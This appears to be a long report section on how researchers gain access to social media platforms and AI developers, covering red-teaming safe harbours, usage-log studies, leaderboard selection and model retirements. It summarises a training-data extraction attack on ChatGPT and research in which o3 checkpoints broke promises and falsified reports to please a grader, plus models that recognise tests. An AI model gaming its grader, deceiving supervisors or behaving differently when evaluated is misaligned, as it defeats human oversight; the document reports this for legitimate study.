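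Joshua Tucker, who co-led the 2020 study, welcomed the new method. He and Jennifer Allen, who had measured the bias in Facebook's link dataset, wrote a commentary in *Science* to accompany the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues. In an extract in CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), they write that companies rarely agree to collaborate and that later changes to a platform may invalidate a collaboration's findings. According to a summary on Fabio Giglietto's website, *Platform-independent experiments on social media*, they think that the focus on individual posts may explain the differing results, and that X's looser moderation under Musk makes a direct comparison difficult. They also ask what a shift of two points out of 100 means in practice. Tucker also co-authored the study by Stray and colleagues, which used the method.

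Meta's control could still have mattered, because it limited which treatments the academics could try. The company had refused to build new features, and a feed that sorts posts by hostility might have counted as one. But the academics would have struggled to run that experiment in 2020 even with Meta's permission. Piccardi and colleagues say that recent language models made it possible to identify hostile posts as they arrive.

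Some of the apparent disagreement also comes from statistical thresholds. Stray and colleagues report a significant fall in polarisation of 0.027 standard deviations. In the 2020 study, a slightly larger fall of 0.031 among people who left Facebook counted as a null result. The two studies used different samples and measures, but a reader who compares only the headlines would think they had found opposite results.

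### Closed accounts and lawsuits

A company can still punish researchers whose work doesn't need its approval. In September 2020, Laura Edelson, Damon McCoy and colleagues at New York University launched the Ad Observatory, a project on political advertising. Thousands of volunteers installed its browser extension, which copied the ads Facebook showed them and Facebook's explanation of why they saw each one. Facebook's public archive of political ads did not include that detailed targeting information.

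The next month, shortly before the election, Facebook told the team to stop collecting data and delete what it had. The team refused. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, which also cut off their access to CrowdTangle and to the archive's API.

Facebook said that the extension broke its rules on scraping and collected information about people who had not agreed to it. There was some basis for this worry, since Kogan's quiz app had gathered data on other people through users who consented. But Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension's code and found that it did not collect personal posts or information about users' friends. The FTC also denied that its consent decree had required the ban.

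Volunteers had given the team data without Facebook's permission, but the team's other research depended on tools that Facebook controlled. Researchers who collect data without a company's permission can lose access to the data the company provides.

AlgorithmWatch had a similar experience that summer. It had recruited about 1,500 volunteers to study which posts Instagram favoured. After Facebook objected that the project broke its terms, the nonprofit shut it down because it feared a lawsuit it could not afford.

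In July 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had published critical reports on hate speech, and accused it of scraping in breach of X's terms. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that X was trying to punish the group for its speech, and X appealed. X's argument about scraping could apply equally to academics, and a defendant has to pay lawyers even if it wins.

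American criminal law is less of a threat to researchers than it once seemed. The academics who brought *Sandvig v. Barr* wanted to create fake accounts to test websites for discrimination. In 2020, a federal court held that breaking a site's terms of service does not by itself violate the main anti-hacking law. A company can still close researchers' accounts or sue them for breach of contract.

### Safe harbours for testing AI

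Researchers need fewer workarounds to test an AI model than to study a social media platform, because they can write every input themselves instead of recruiting users and waiting to see what appears in their feeds. But developers' terms often forbid trying to get around a model's safeguards, which safety researchers may need to do to find out whether the safeguards work.

In 2023, a team found that ChatGPT, when asked to repeat a word forever, would eventually produce passages from its training data, some with people's contact details. The researchers told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. ChatGPT later began to answer such prompts with a warning that they might violate its terms. OpenAI had good reason to block them, but someone checking whether the flaw was still there could now appear to be breaking the rules. Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen after he used its image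 generator to show that it could reproduce frames from films.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed two protections for researchers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. "Red teaming" means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Developers would promise not to sue people who do safety research in good faith and follow accepted rules for reporting flaws (a legal safe harbour), and not to suspend their accounts (a technical safe harbour). More than 350 researchers and others signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

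The second promise is harder to keep, because a developer's software can detect only that requests look dangerous, and a criminal can claim to be a researcher. Under the proposal, developers could let trusted outside bodies, such as universities, vouch for researchers in advance, or they could give suspended users a fair and transparent appeal. Either would give the company whose product the researcher is testing less control over the decision.

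*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) recommends standard reports for the flaws researchers find, disclosure programmes that cover more than security bugs and include a legal safe harbour, and a shared system that passes reports to every affected company. Sharing reports matters because a trick that defeats one model often works on others.

Developers have adopted parts of this. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues report that, in response to an early draft, OpenAI extended its existing promise to security researchers to cover academic research on model safety. They thought the promise's scope was still ambiguous. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt.

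The broadest commitment is in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. By signing its safety chapter, developers of the most advanced models promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who follow certain rules. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign. The promise is part of a measure under which developers give selected evaluators free access, so it may not cover someone who tests a public chatbot without applying.

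A safe harbour protects a researcher's tests but does not give her records of how other people use the model. She can ask users for those. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, offered people free use of OpenAI's models if they agreed to let it collect and publish their conversations. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting dataset of about a million conversations. Researchers can also ask ChatGPT users to export and donate their chat histories.

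Other teams can analyse the *WildChat* conversations, unlike the logs behind OpenAI's study of ChatGPT. But people who know that strangers may read their chats probably avoid some subjects, and those who use a research institute's website are unlikely to resemble ChatGPT's ordinary customers. A study of teenagers who confide in chatbots would need the conversations that its volunteers are least likely to share.

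## On what terms do academics now work with AI developers?

Academics still need a developer's cooperation to obtain representative user logs or a model's training checkpoints. By late 2026, developers were giving academics free use of public models under published terms. OpenAI had also taken part in joint studies of user logs and of models never released to the public, but the papers from those studies reveal much less about the partners' terms.

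### Free credits for public models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all give academics credit towards the cost of using their models through an API. The main terms, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research*, are these:

| | OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Anthropic AI for Science | Gemini Academic Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credits | Up to $1,000, valid for 12 months | Up to $50,000 per project | Amount not listed |
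| Purpose | Research on the risks, workings and social effects of AI | Scientific research, especially in biology | Evaluation of AI, scientific discovery, robotics and other fields |
| Decisions | Every three months | Monthly | Monthly |

Academics who receive credits from a developer choose the question, collect the data themselves and pay for everything except the model, but the developer decides whom to support. OpenAI considers how well a proposal fits the programme's priorities, according to its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*. Anthropic selects researchers "in its sole discretion" and screens their proposals for biological risks.

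A developer could use these choices to favour friendly research, but it has far less power over academics than Facebook had over the researchers who needed its data. An academic who doesn't get credits can buy the same access, and Anthropic tells applicants who can't wait for a decision that they can do this. A refusal most affects academics who have no other funding. OpenAI says it particularly wants to help researchers with few resources, though $1,000 won't pay for a large study.

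The published terms also leave academics free to publish. Under its *Sharing & publication policy*, OpenAI welcomes research on its API and does not require anyone to submit a draft. It asks researchers to report safety and security problems immediately, and warns that it may act to protect users if a paper concerns security or misuse. Anthropic's rules for AI for Science give the company no right to review papers.

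Developers can still withdraw their support. Google can remove credits at its discretion, and Anthropic can change or cancel its programme. Researchers who change university can't take their OpenAI credits with them. Credits also don't give researchers a safe harbour. OpenAI and Anthropic apply their usual rules to the researchers they support, so someone who tests a model's safeguards could lose her account, although OpenAI lets her appeal.

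An academic with free credits has the same kind of access as a paying customer. Anthropic gives access to its unreleased models only through "a very limited number of pre-deployment testing partnerships". The outside testers it names, none of which is a university, are the UK's AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and the nonprofit METR.

Much of the free access is for scientists who want to use AI, not study it. OpenAI promised 100,000 researchers free access in *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026). Under the terms from 23 November, a successful applicant gets three ChatGPT Plus accounts for up to a year. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* lists seven eligible fields, including computer science, mathematics and biology but no social science. A political scientist studying what voters hear from chatbots would have to apply for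 the $1,000 instead. Anthropic also offers laboratories free accounts under its *Claude Team plan for scientists* (2026). It has run a separate programme of credits for AI safety research, which in 2025 it limited to public models.

Scientists who accept free access may become research subjects. Anthropic requires those in AI for Science to take part in surveys and interviews, and may publish the combined results. It may also use their names and photographs in advertising without asking again. OpenAI may study how academics use their free accounts. These conditions are understandable for a free product, but a researcher who has appeared in a company's advertisements may have to explain this if she later evaluates its models.

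### Emotional use: logs and a trial

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran two studies of whether using ChatGPT affects people's emotional well-being, one an analysis of user logs and the other a randomised trial (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*).

OpenAI's staff analysed the logs using 25 classifiers they had written. Each used a language model to answer a question about a conversation, such as whether ChatGPT had called the user by a pet name. The team ran the classifiers on more than three million conversations without anyone reading the text. To find heavy users, it picked out the 1,000 people who had sent the most messages in ChatGPT's advanced voice mode on a given day, and kept adding to the list. It compared these heavy users with a random sample of other voice users.

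Even among about 6,000 heavy users, most rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. In the top tenth, the emotional signs appeared regularly, and for a few people in more than half of conversations. An outsider would struggle to find such people. If one user in a thousand relied on ChatGPT for companionship, a survey of 2,000 users would reach about two of them.

Researchers can't tell from the logs whether ChatGPT changed anyone's life, since a person might talk to it more after a divorce or a move to a new city. OpenAI and MIT therefore designed and ran the trial together. They recruited 2,539 people, gave them accounts and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The team randomly gave each participant a text-only version, a voice with a neutral personality or a voice with a more engaging one. It also assigned them personal topics, practical topics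 or no set topics. This made nine groups, averaging 109 people each by the end.

The partners registered their main questions in advance and obtained approval from an ethics board. They measured loneliness, contact with friends and family, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and signs of addiction to it. For the same amount of use, people with either voice reported less loneliness, dependence and addiction than people with text. However, people who used the neutral voice for longer had less contact with others and showed more signs of addiction than text users.

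People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier and less sociable, but the trial can't show that the extra time was the cause. Participants chose how much to use it beyond the required minimum, and those with less social contact at the start tended to use it more. The correlation between time spent and the change in social contact was −0.217, so differences in time account for only about 5% of the variation in that change (r² = 0.047).

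Overall, participants became less lonely but also socialised less. The study had no comparison group that went without a chatbot, so nobody can tell whether ChatGPT caused either change. More than 60% of the people recruited did not complete the study, and those who stayed may have differed from those who left.

Doing both studies prevented a likely mistake. In an early sample of 398,707 conversations, most classifiers found emotional signs three to ten times as often in voice chats as in text chats. Anyone with only the logs might have concluded that using voice led to more emotional conversations. But when the researchers assigned voice or text at random, they found no clear evidence of this. The most likely explanation is that people who want an emotional conversation choose to talk instead of type.

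The academics had less influence over the half of the project that depended more on OpenAI. MIT's researchers advised on the questions for a survey of ChatGPT users, but OpenAI's staff analysed the logs. Both sides analysed the trial. A university team with enough money could run a similar trial alone by building a chatbot on a developer's API and giving it different personalities.

Money would be a serious obstacle, though. Each participant who finished received $100, for a total of about $98,000, nearly a hundred times OpenAI's largest grant of research credits. The paper's main text does not identify who paid.

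OpenAI published the wording of its classifiers, so other teams can apply them to conversations that users donate. Those teams can test whether the classifiers produce sensible results, but they can't check whether OpenAI's figures for its own users are right.

### Economists inside the company

*How People Use ChatGPT* had a different mix of company and university authors: OpenAI's economists wrote it with David Deming of Harvard. The affiliations can be hard to interpret. Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute lists the first author, Aaron Chatterji, as a professor at Duke University, but OpenAI groups him with its own economists when it describes the study.

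Chatterji and colleagues used software to classify a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations by topic and purpose. They estimate that about a tenth of the world's adults were using ChatGPT by July 2025. Messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70% of the total. Most early users were men, but the gender gap had narrowed greatly.

A company's logs are the best source for figures like these. Without them, outsiders can't measure how much people who donate their chats differ from other users. A representative sample also corrects impressions that come from unusual cases. For example, self-expression and computer programming both turned out to be small parts of ordinary use.

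OpenAI reported 700 million weekly ChatGPT users, so a habit shared by 1% of them would involve seven million people. Phang and colleagues warn that averages across the whole platform may hide any effects on the most emotionally involved users. A finding that most people ask ChatGPT for practical help therefore doesn't rule out serious harm to a minority.

Deming told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that use was "more wholesome and practical than I expected". He added that the results were not a very good story for people who predicted huge productivity gains, a conclusion unlikely to help OpenAI's marketing. The number of people using AI can't establish a right to it, but OpenAI wrote in its announcement that growing adoption supported its belief that access to AI should be "a basic right".

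Tom Cunningham, one of the paper's authors, later left OpenAI, in September 2025, amid a dispute about its research. METR's *Tom Cunningham* confirms that he worked on the study as an OpenAI economist. In a WIRED report excerpted in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, four unnamed people said that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, Cunningham wrote in a farewell message that his team was torn between serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". OpenAI said that it had only expanded the team's scope.

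The sources for these claims are anonymous, and a dispute over later work would not show that anyone altered the ChatGPT study. But King and Persily predicted this kind of conflict when they wrote that employees get access to data but need permission to publish. Adding Deming, a Harvard professor, to the team does not remove the conflict, because he can speak freely about a finished paper but still needs OpenAI's data to write the next one.

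Anthropic has tried another approach to usage data. Since February 2025 it has published six Economic Index reports, each drawing on millions of anonymised conversations with its model Claude, and it releases the dataset behind the analysis. Economists can use that dataset without joining Anthropic's team or showing the company a draft. But Anthropic decides what the dataset records, and economists can't check its categories against the original conversations.

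### Copies of o3 from a single training run

Apollo Research's work with OpenAI is a useful test of what outsiders can do with models that only the developer holds, although Apollo is not a university.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* tries to distinguish a model that aims for a high score in training from one that does what its developer intends. The score comes from software called a grader, which rates the model's answers. Ordinary testing can't tell the two models apart, because they behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers therefore had to create a conflict between what the grader rewards and what the developer intends.

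The team trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing a task by any means and OpenAI leaders who insist on honesty. The second copy's documents reversed those preferences. The team then gave both copies a programming task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish only by using it.

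| Stage of o3's training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader from the documents. The researchers found a similar pattern in a test that tempted the model to falsify a report.

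They also tested harmless choices, such as whether to write code with single or double quotation marks. They trained 36 copies of each of four checkpoints, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of authorities and two directions of disagreement. The authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leaders and EU law. As the grader's influence grew during training, the balance among the other three changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints had just absorbed all the documents better, the gaps between the other authorities should have grown too.

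The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The checkpoints had no safety training, so the percentages do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. Training on invented documents might also have changed the copies in unintended ways. The paper acknowledges all these limits.

Universities can check the method without OpenAI's help, because the researchers first tried it on gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download. They trained three versions, each to favour a known authority, and tested whether the method could identify which. It identified the grader and OpenAI's leaders well, but users less reliably. They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b whose training by the safety group Redwood Research had taught it to cheat on programming tests. On one choice of coding style, that version shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage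 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

An academic could repeat those tests or train her own small model and save checkpoints, but she would not learn from either what happened in a commercial training run.

Apollo also shaped the project from the start. Alexander Meinke of Apollo came up with the research direction and supervised the work, while an OpenAI researcher carried out most of the training. OpenAI put its name to the paper, which calls the late checkpoint's behaviour "a clear alignment failure". The company was evidently willing to publish at least one embarrassing result, but readers cannot know what it may have refused to study.

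### The three studies on Wagner's criteria

Wagner's four conditions for independent research, from his report on the 2020 election study, can be applied to these AI studies with small changes, such as replacing raw platform data with a checkpoint. The table adds publication rights and an outside observer, and marks information missing from a paper's main text or, for *How People Use ChatGPT*, from its abstract.

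| | OpenAI and MIT | *How People Use ChatGPT* | Apollo and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding not wholly from the company | Not in main text | Not in abstract | Not in main text |
| Outsiders had the raw data | Partly: trial data, while OpenAI analysed the logs | Not in abstract; software classified the conversations | Partly: OpenAI did most of the training; direct access not in main text |
| Outsiders could learn from insiders | Yes, through co-authors; extent not in main text | Yes, through co-authors; extent not in abstract | Yes, through co-authors; extent not in main text |
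| Outsiders guided priorities | Partly: helped to design the trial | Not in abstract | Yes: Apollo proposed the direction |
| Outsiders could publish without approval | Not in main text | Not in abstract | Not in main text |
| Outside observer | None in main text | None in abstract | None in main text |

An abstract would not normally describe a contract or an observer, so the middle column is weak evidence about that study's terms. The gaps in the other two columns matter more. Both papers list each author's contributions, but neither main text explains who could stop publication or who would have had the final say if the partners had disagreed about a result.

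The missing information leaves readers with less to judge by than they had in 2023, when they knew that the academics studying Facebook took no money from Meta, held the control rights and worked in front of an observer. That doesn't show that OpenAI controlled the findings. An ethics board approved the MIT trial, but such boards exist to protect participants and don't attend the partners' meetings to see how disagreements are settled.

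In all three studies, company researchers and outsiders worked on the same team, so the outsiders could ask about things that no public document covers. Wagner saw the weakness of this arrangement at Meta, where academics received honest answers but did not always know what to ask. Without an observer's account, readers can't tell whether the same thing happened at OpenAI.

The MIT researchers led a separate, fuller paper on the trial, which gave them further protection because they could present the results in their own words. Four OpenAI employees co-authored that paper too.

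## Where does the comparison with AI developers hold, and where does it fail?

Facebook changed its feed while academics were studying it, and Meta later closed CrowdTangle while many academics still depended on it. Researchers who test AI models have had similar trouble, mostly without a formal partnership. AI developers have since addressed some of these researchers' complaints, which paying customers often shared.

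### One name, several models

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave early evidence of how much two versions of a model can differ under the same product name. They asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether each of the same 1,000 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while the older GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6% to 76.2% over the same three months.

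GPT-4's ability to do arithmetic had probably not declined. The prompt told it to work step by step, and the March version did so, writing 638 characters on average. The June version usually gave a one-word answer, and it classed the number as not prime about 99% of the time. Half the numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "not prime" would score 50%.

Chen and colleagues could make the comparison because OpenAI still offered both versions through its API. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, could request the model only as "gpt-5-chat-latest", a name OpenAI provided so that researchers could test the model behind ChatGPT. In October 2025 they had a simulated user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas talk to it for 20 turns at a time, and compared the results with another project's tests from August. In August, harmful behaviour such as reinforcing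 a delusion outweighed helpful behaviour such as suggesting outside support by about ten to one. In October, helpful behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour by a similar ratio. The comparison used only 14 opening prompts, and different teams ran the two tests. But GPT-4o scored about the same both times, so the change of team probably doesn't explain the reversal.

OpenAI can point a model name ending in "latest" to a new version at any time. Its *Changelog* records one such update in August 2026, and its *Model release notes* list changes to ChatGPT, such as a more conversational default personality in January 2026. Even a researcher who follows both logs can't assume that the API gives her what ordinary users get. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o suggested outside help 40 times as often in ChatGPT as through the API.

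Developers now promise more stability than they did in 2023. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each model ID refers to a single version whose weights and configuration never change. The software around the model, including the classifiers that screen for unsafe content, can change, and this occasionally changes behaviour slightly. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* says customers can lock in a fixed version to keep the model's behaviour consistent, but it lists no dated version.

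A product built on an AI model can change even when the model version in the API does not. In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes that worsened Claude Code, its tool for programmers, while the API stayed the same. On 4 March it lowered the default amount of reasoning, a change it announced inside the product. On 26 March it introduced a bug that made the model keep losing its earlier reasoning, and on 16 April it instructed the model to keep its answers short. Users complained, but the company's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first. Anthropic had undone all three changes by 20 April. Its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the dates, the reasons and the models affected.

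Anyone who tested Claude Code that spring can use those dates to decide which results to discard, but outsiders still can't do the same for most of Facebook's break-glass measures.

### Which version gets tested?

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a project at the University of California, Berkeley. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to score each model, and a high rank brings the model's developer a lot of publicity.

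In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues examined how developers used Chatbot Arena between January and March 2025. Meta tested 27 private versions on the main leaderboard before it released Llama 4, or 43 counting a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. Google tested ten. Developers did not have to publish the scores of private versions, so they could test many and reveal only the best. The team found no private tests by academic laboratories.

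Choosing the best score can mislead readers even if every vote is honest. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Arena, as the site is now called, replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was noise. That is correct, but a developer can benefit from noise by keeping only its highest score. If it submits 27 identical copies and the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 10 points (roughly what the published margins imply), the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average.

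The advantage shrinks as more people vote and the errors get smaller. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a critique of the paper's simulation, reports negligible differences among 50 identical submissions. But developers normally test versions that differ. When Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger model, their scores were 38 points apart, with nine other models in between. Picking the better version is ordinary product development if the developer then releases it.

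In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Arena's leaderboard, which puzzled users because they did not find it that good. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* repeats a likely explanation, that Meta had submitted a version "optimized for conversationality" that the public did not have. Arena responded that it had helped Meta with testing before release, as it had many other developers.

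Arena also denied favouring large companies, saying that any developer could submit as many private versions as the site had room for. Singh and colleagues suspect that only some developers knew this. Both could be right, because developers who hadn't heard of the rule couldn't use it. Several of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard, and they acknowledge that submitting models there prompted the study. Their co-authors came from universities and a nonprofit. Arena's reply disputed what the private tests meant but did not dispute that they took place.

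Arena has since tightened its rules. Under a policy updated on 30 April 2026, a developer that tests a model before release must confirm in writing that the public will get the identical model. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can test the public one. A developer could still test several versions and release the one that happened to score highest, but it can't advertise a different model's score.

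King and Persily worried that a company would block papers it didn't like. An AI developer can create the same bias without interfering with any paper, by choosing which version of a model gets a public score. Arena was able to impose a rule against some of this selection because developers wanted to appear on its leaderboard, whereas Social Science One had little that Facebook needed.

### Withdrawn models

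In March 2023, OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a model that wrote computer code. (It later reused the name for other coding products.) AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* found 96 computer science papers with Codex in their abstracts. Nobody could repeat their experiments without the model. If a newer model gave a different result, researchers could not tell whether the original paper was wrong or the models differed.

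Codex was a free trial product, and OpenAI responded quickly to the complaints. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* quotes the company as saying it had not realised how much people liked the model and would "continue to support it for researchers". The offer was for a limited time, and researchers had to apply without an explanation of how OpenAI would choose among them. OpenAI did keep the model running for a while. Its *Outage on code-davinci-002* (2023) records a fault in a Codex model on 2 June, ten weeks after the official withdrawal.

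OpenAI now gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and three months for specialised versions. Preview models may get only two weeks. Anthropic has moved the other way. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* promised at least six months' notice, with a footnote, and named a date at least a year after launch until which each model would stay available. The current *Model deprecations* page promises 60 days. These are some recent and approaching retirements from the two companies' APIs:

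| Model | Date of version | Retirement | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 20 months |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | August 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 29 months |

Anthropic admits that researchers lose access to models they need "for ongoing and comparative studies". It retires models mainly because the cost of keeping them running grows roughly in line with their number. It made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026 but still offers to paying subscribers and to API users who apply. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the company intends to grant API requests "liberally" but does not promise to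 do the same for other models. OpenAI may sell customers dedicated computing capacity so they can keep using a retired model, but few academics could afford it. Google's *Model versions* describes its retired models as permanently deactivated.

Developers sometimes restore a model they have withdrawn. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports that OpenAI brought GPT-4o back to ChatGPT for paying customers after users protested its removal. Meta closed CrowdTangle on schedule despite a large petition, but the signers were not paying for the tool. When companies rely on a product, researchers who study it benefit from the notice those customers receive. But a researcher trying to repeat an experiment needs the old model and can't switch to a better one, as a business usually can.

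### Who owned the maths problems?

In November 2024, the research organisation Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know that OpenAI was paying for the work. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could see all the problems, and all the solutions except those for a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising.

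Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement publicly. It received permission shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model, and then named OpenAI as a partner without explaining who owned the problems or could see the answers. It explained this only in a later clarification, after contributors and others had raised concerns. Epoch AI accepted that it should have been more open with the mathematicians and said its contract had not stopped it from telling them that an AI company was the sponsor.

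OpenAI had no veto over results. Epoch AI could test any developer's model on the problems and publish the scores, which gave it more freedom than academics had in many earlier partnerships with Facebook. But a developer with the answers could train a model on them, and outsiders would have trouble detecting it. Nothing in Epoch AI's account suggests that OpenAI did so.

The 50 withheld solutions provide a partial check, because a model trained on the other answers should do worse on those problems. But the set is small. If a model solves half of it, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so the check could reveal a large unfair advantage but not a modest one.

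Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they started work, and its *Our funding* page now lists donors with dates and amounts. The 2020 election study was more open from the start, since Facebook publicly announced its role before the experiments began. FrontierMath looks more like the social media papers in which Bak-Coleman and colleagues found undisclosed ties to industry.

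### What researchers can do without asking

These cases closely resemble the social media precedent, but academics can experiment on a released AI model without the developer's help, whereas the 2020 election study needed Meta's engineers to change the feed. Researchers can go further with models whose weights they can download, because the developer can't later withdraw or change their copy.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, shows what they gain. He trained copies of two small downloadable models on medical advice, varying how much of it was subtly harmful. One model, from the Qwen family, normally reasons step by step before it answers. Even when three quarters of the training advice was harmful, its answers looked no worse than those of a copy trained on correct advice. But measurements of its internal activity shifted steadily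 as the harmful share rose. When Kaplan switched off the reasoning, the answers shifted too.

Someone with only black-box access would have missed the internal change, and would have seen the change in behaviour only if the developer let them switch off the reasoning. Developers can also remove such options. Chen and colleagues made GPT-4's answers less random by lowering a setting called temperature. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's API no longer accepts that setting. OpenAI is closing its self-service tool for fine-tuning, the further training of a model on a customer's own examples. It stopped accepting new users in May 2026, and existing users can't start new fine-tuning jobs after 6 January 2027. Researchers who want to test how training changes behaviour will depend more on downloadable models, which may not behave like the ones most people use.

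An AI developer therefore has less control over research on its released models than Meta has over research on its platforms, but about as much over research that uses chat logs, training checkpoints or unreleased models. Kirgis and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot check the usage figures companies publish.

### Weights, chat logs and privacy

Privacy was Facebook's main argument against sharing data. That argument applies much less to an AI model's weights, which are not a record of individual people's actions, although a model can reproduce personal details from its training data. Developers' main concerns about sharing weights are trade secrets and security.

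Security can even be a reason not to keep an old model. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to preserve its models' weights, which would at least let it reopen one for research. Haggstrom argues in *On model weight preservation* that this could be reckless if a model were dangerous enough, because someone might steal the weights or the model might copy itself elsewhere. That objection is weak for a model as old as Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic still offers to paying customers, but it could matter for a future model with dangerous abilities.

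Facebook released its link data with noise added, a compromise that would not work for a model's weights. Researchers could correct their estimates for noise in a table of clicks, but adding noise to the weights would give them a different model to study. A developer can instead let researchers run tests on its own computers, much as the platforms do with clean rooms.

The privacy reasons for caution with chat logs are stronger than those Facebook gave for withholding its link data. A public Facebook post already had an audience, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about an illness or a failing marriage usually expects no one else to read the conversation. Removing the person's name may not hide their identity if they mention a rare job in a small town. Developers could release counts of topics with added noise, as Facebook did with clicks, but a researcher studying how a chatbot responds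 to a suicidal teenager needs the conversation itself.

### Models that recognise a test

Facebook's engineers could change the feed while academics were studying it, but the feed's software could not detect an experiment. A language model sometimes detects that it is being tested and may then behave differently. Kaplan cites evidence that larger models are better at this. He also describes a case, reported by Anthropic in 2026, in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment because the model seemed to detect the evaluation.

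Researchers disagree about how much this distorts results. Kaplan cites one study in which reasoning models that mentioned being tested behaved much the same anyway. In his own experiments, the questions that looked most like tests produced shifts no smaller than the others did, though he could not rule out an effect. He used small models, and a more capable model might be better at hiding how it would behave outside a test.

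One remedy is to look inside the model. In another experiment Kaplan describes, researchers trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in the test as it did with real users. Another is to compare test results with records of ordinary use. For a closed model, both remedies require the developer's cooperation. As models get better at recognising tests, academics will need that cooperation more, even though anyone can still send the model questions.

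### Three years is too long

The experiments in the 2020 election study ended in December 2020, and the first papers appeared 31 months later. On that schedule, a study of any model in the table of retirements would have been published after the model was retired, even if the team had finished testing on the day of release. Outsiders could then have checked the results only if the developer made an exception.

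Slow research can still be useful if its question is not about one product. Apollo Research and OpenAI studied checkpoints of o3, a model that OpenAI is about to retire, but their finding that training made the model more inclined to please its grader could help people who train its successors. An estimate of how often o3 gives bad medical advice would lose most of its value when people stopped using o3. Facebook's feed had also changed by 2023, so social media research has the same problem, though to a lesser degree.

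Older models may also be easier to get. A developer has fewer trade secrets to protect in a model that it and its rivals have surpassed, so it might share checkpoints of a retired model that it would not have shared at launch. Such access would suit research on how training works but not research meant to warn current users.

### Good publicity for developers

Meta got scientific credibility from the 2020 study, and Clegg used the study's first results to defend the company. AI developers have another reason to welcome outside tests, because good scores help sell their models. Meta submitted dozens of versions to Chatbot Arena, and OpenAI paid for a test of mathematical ability that could also be used on its rivals' models.

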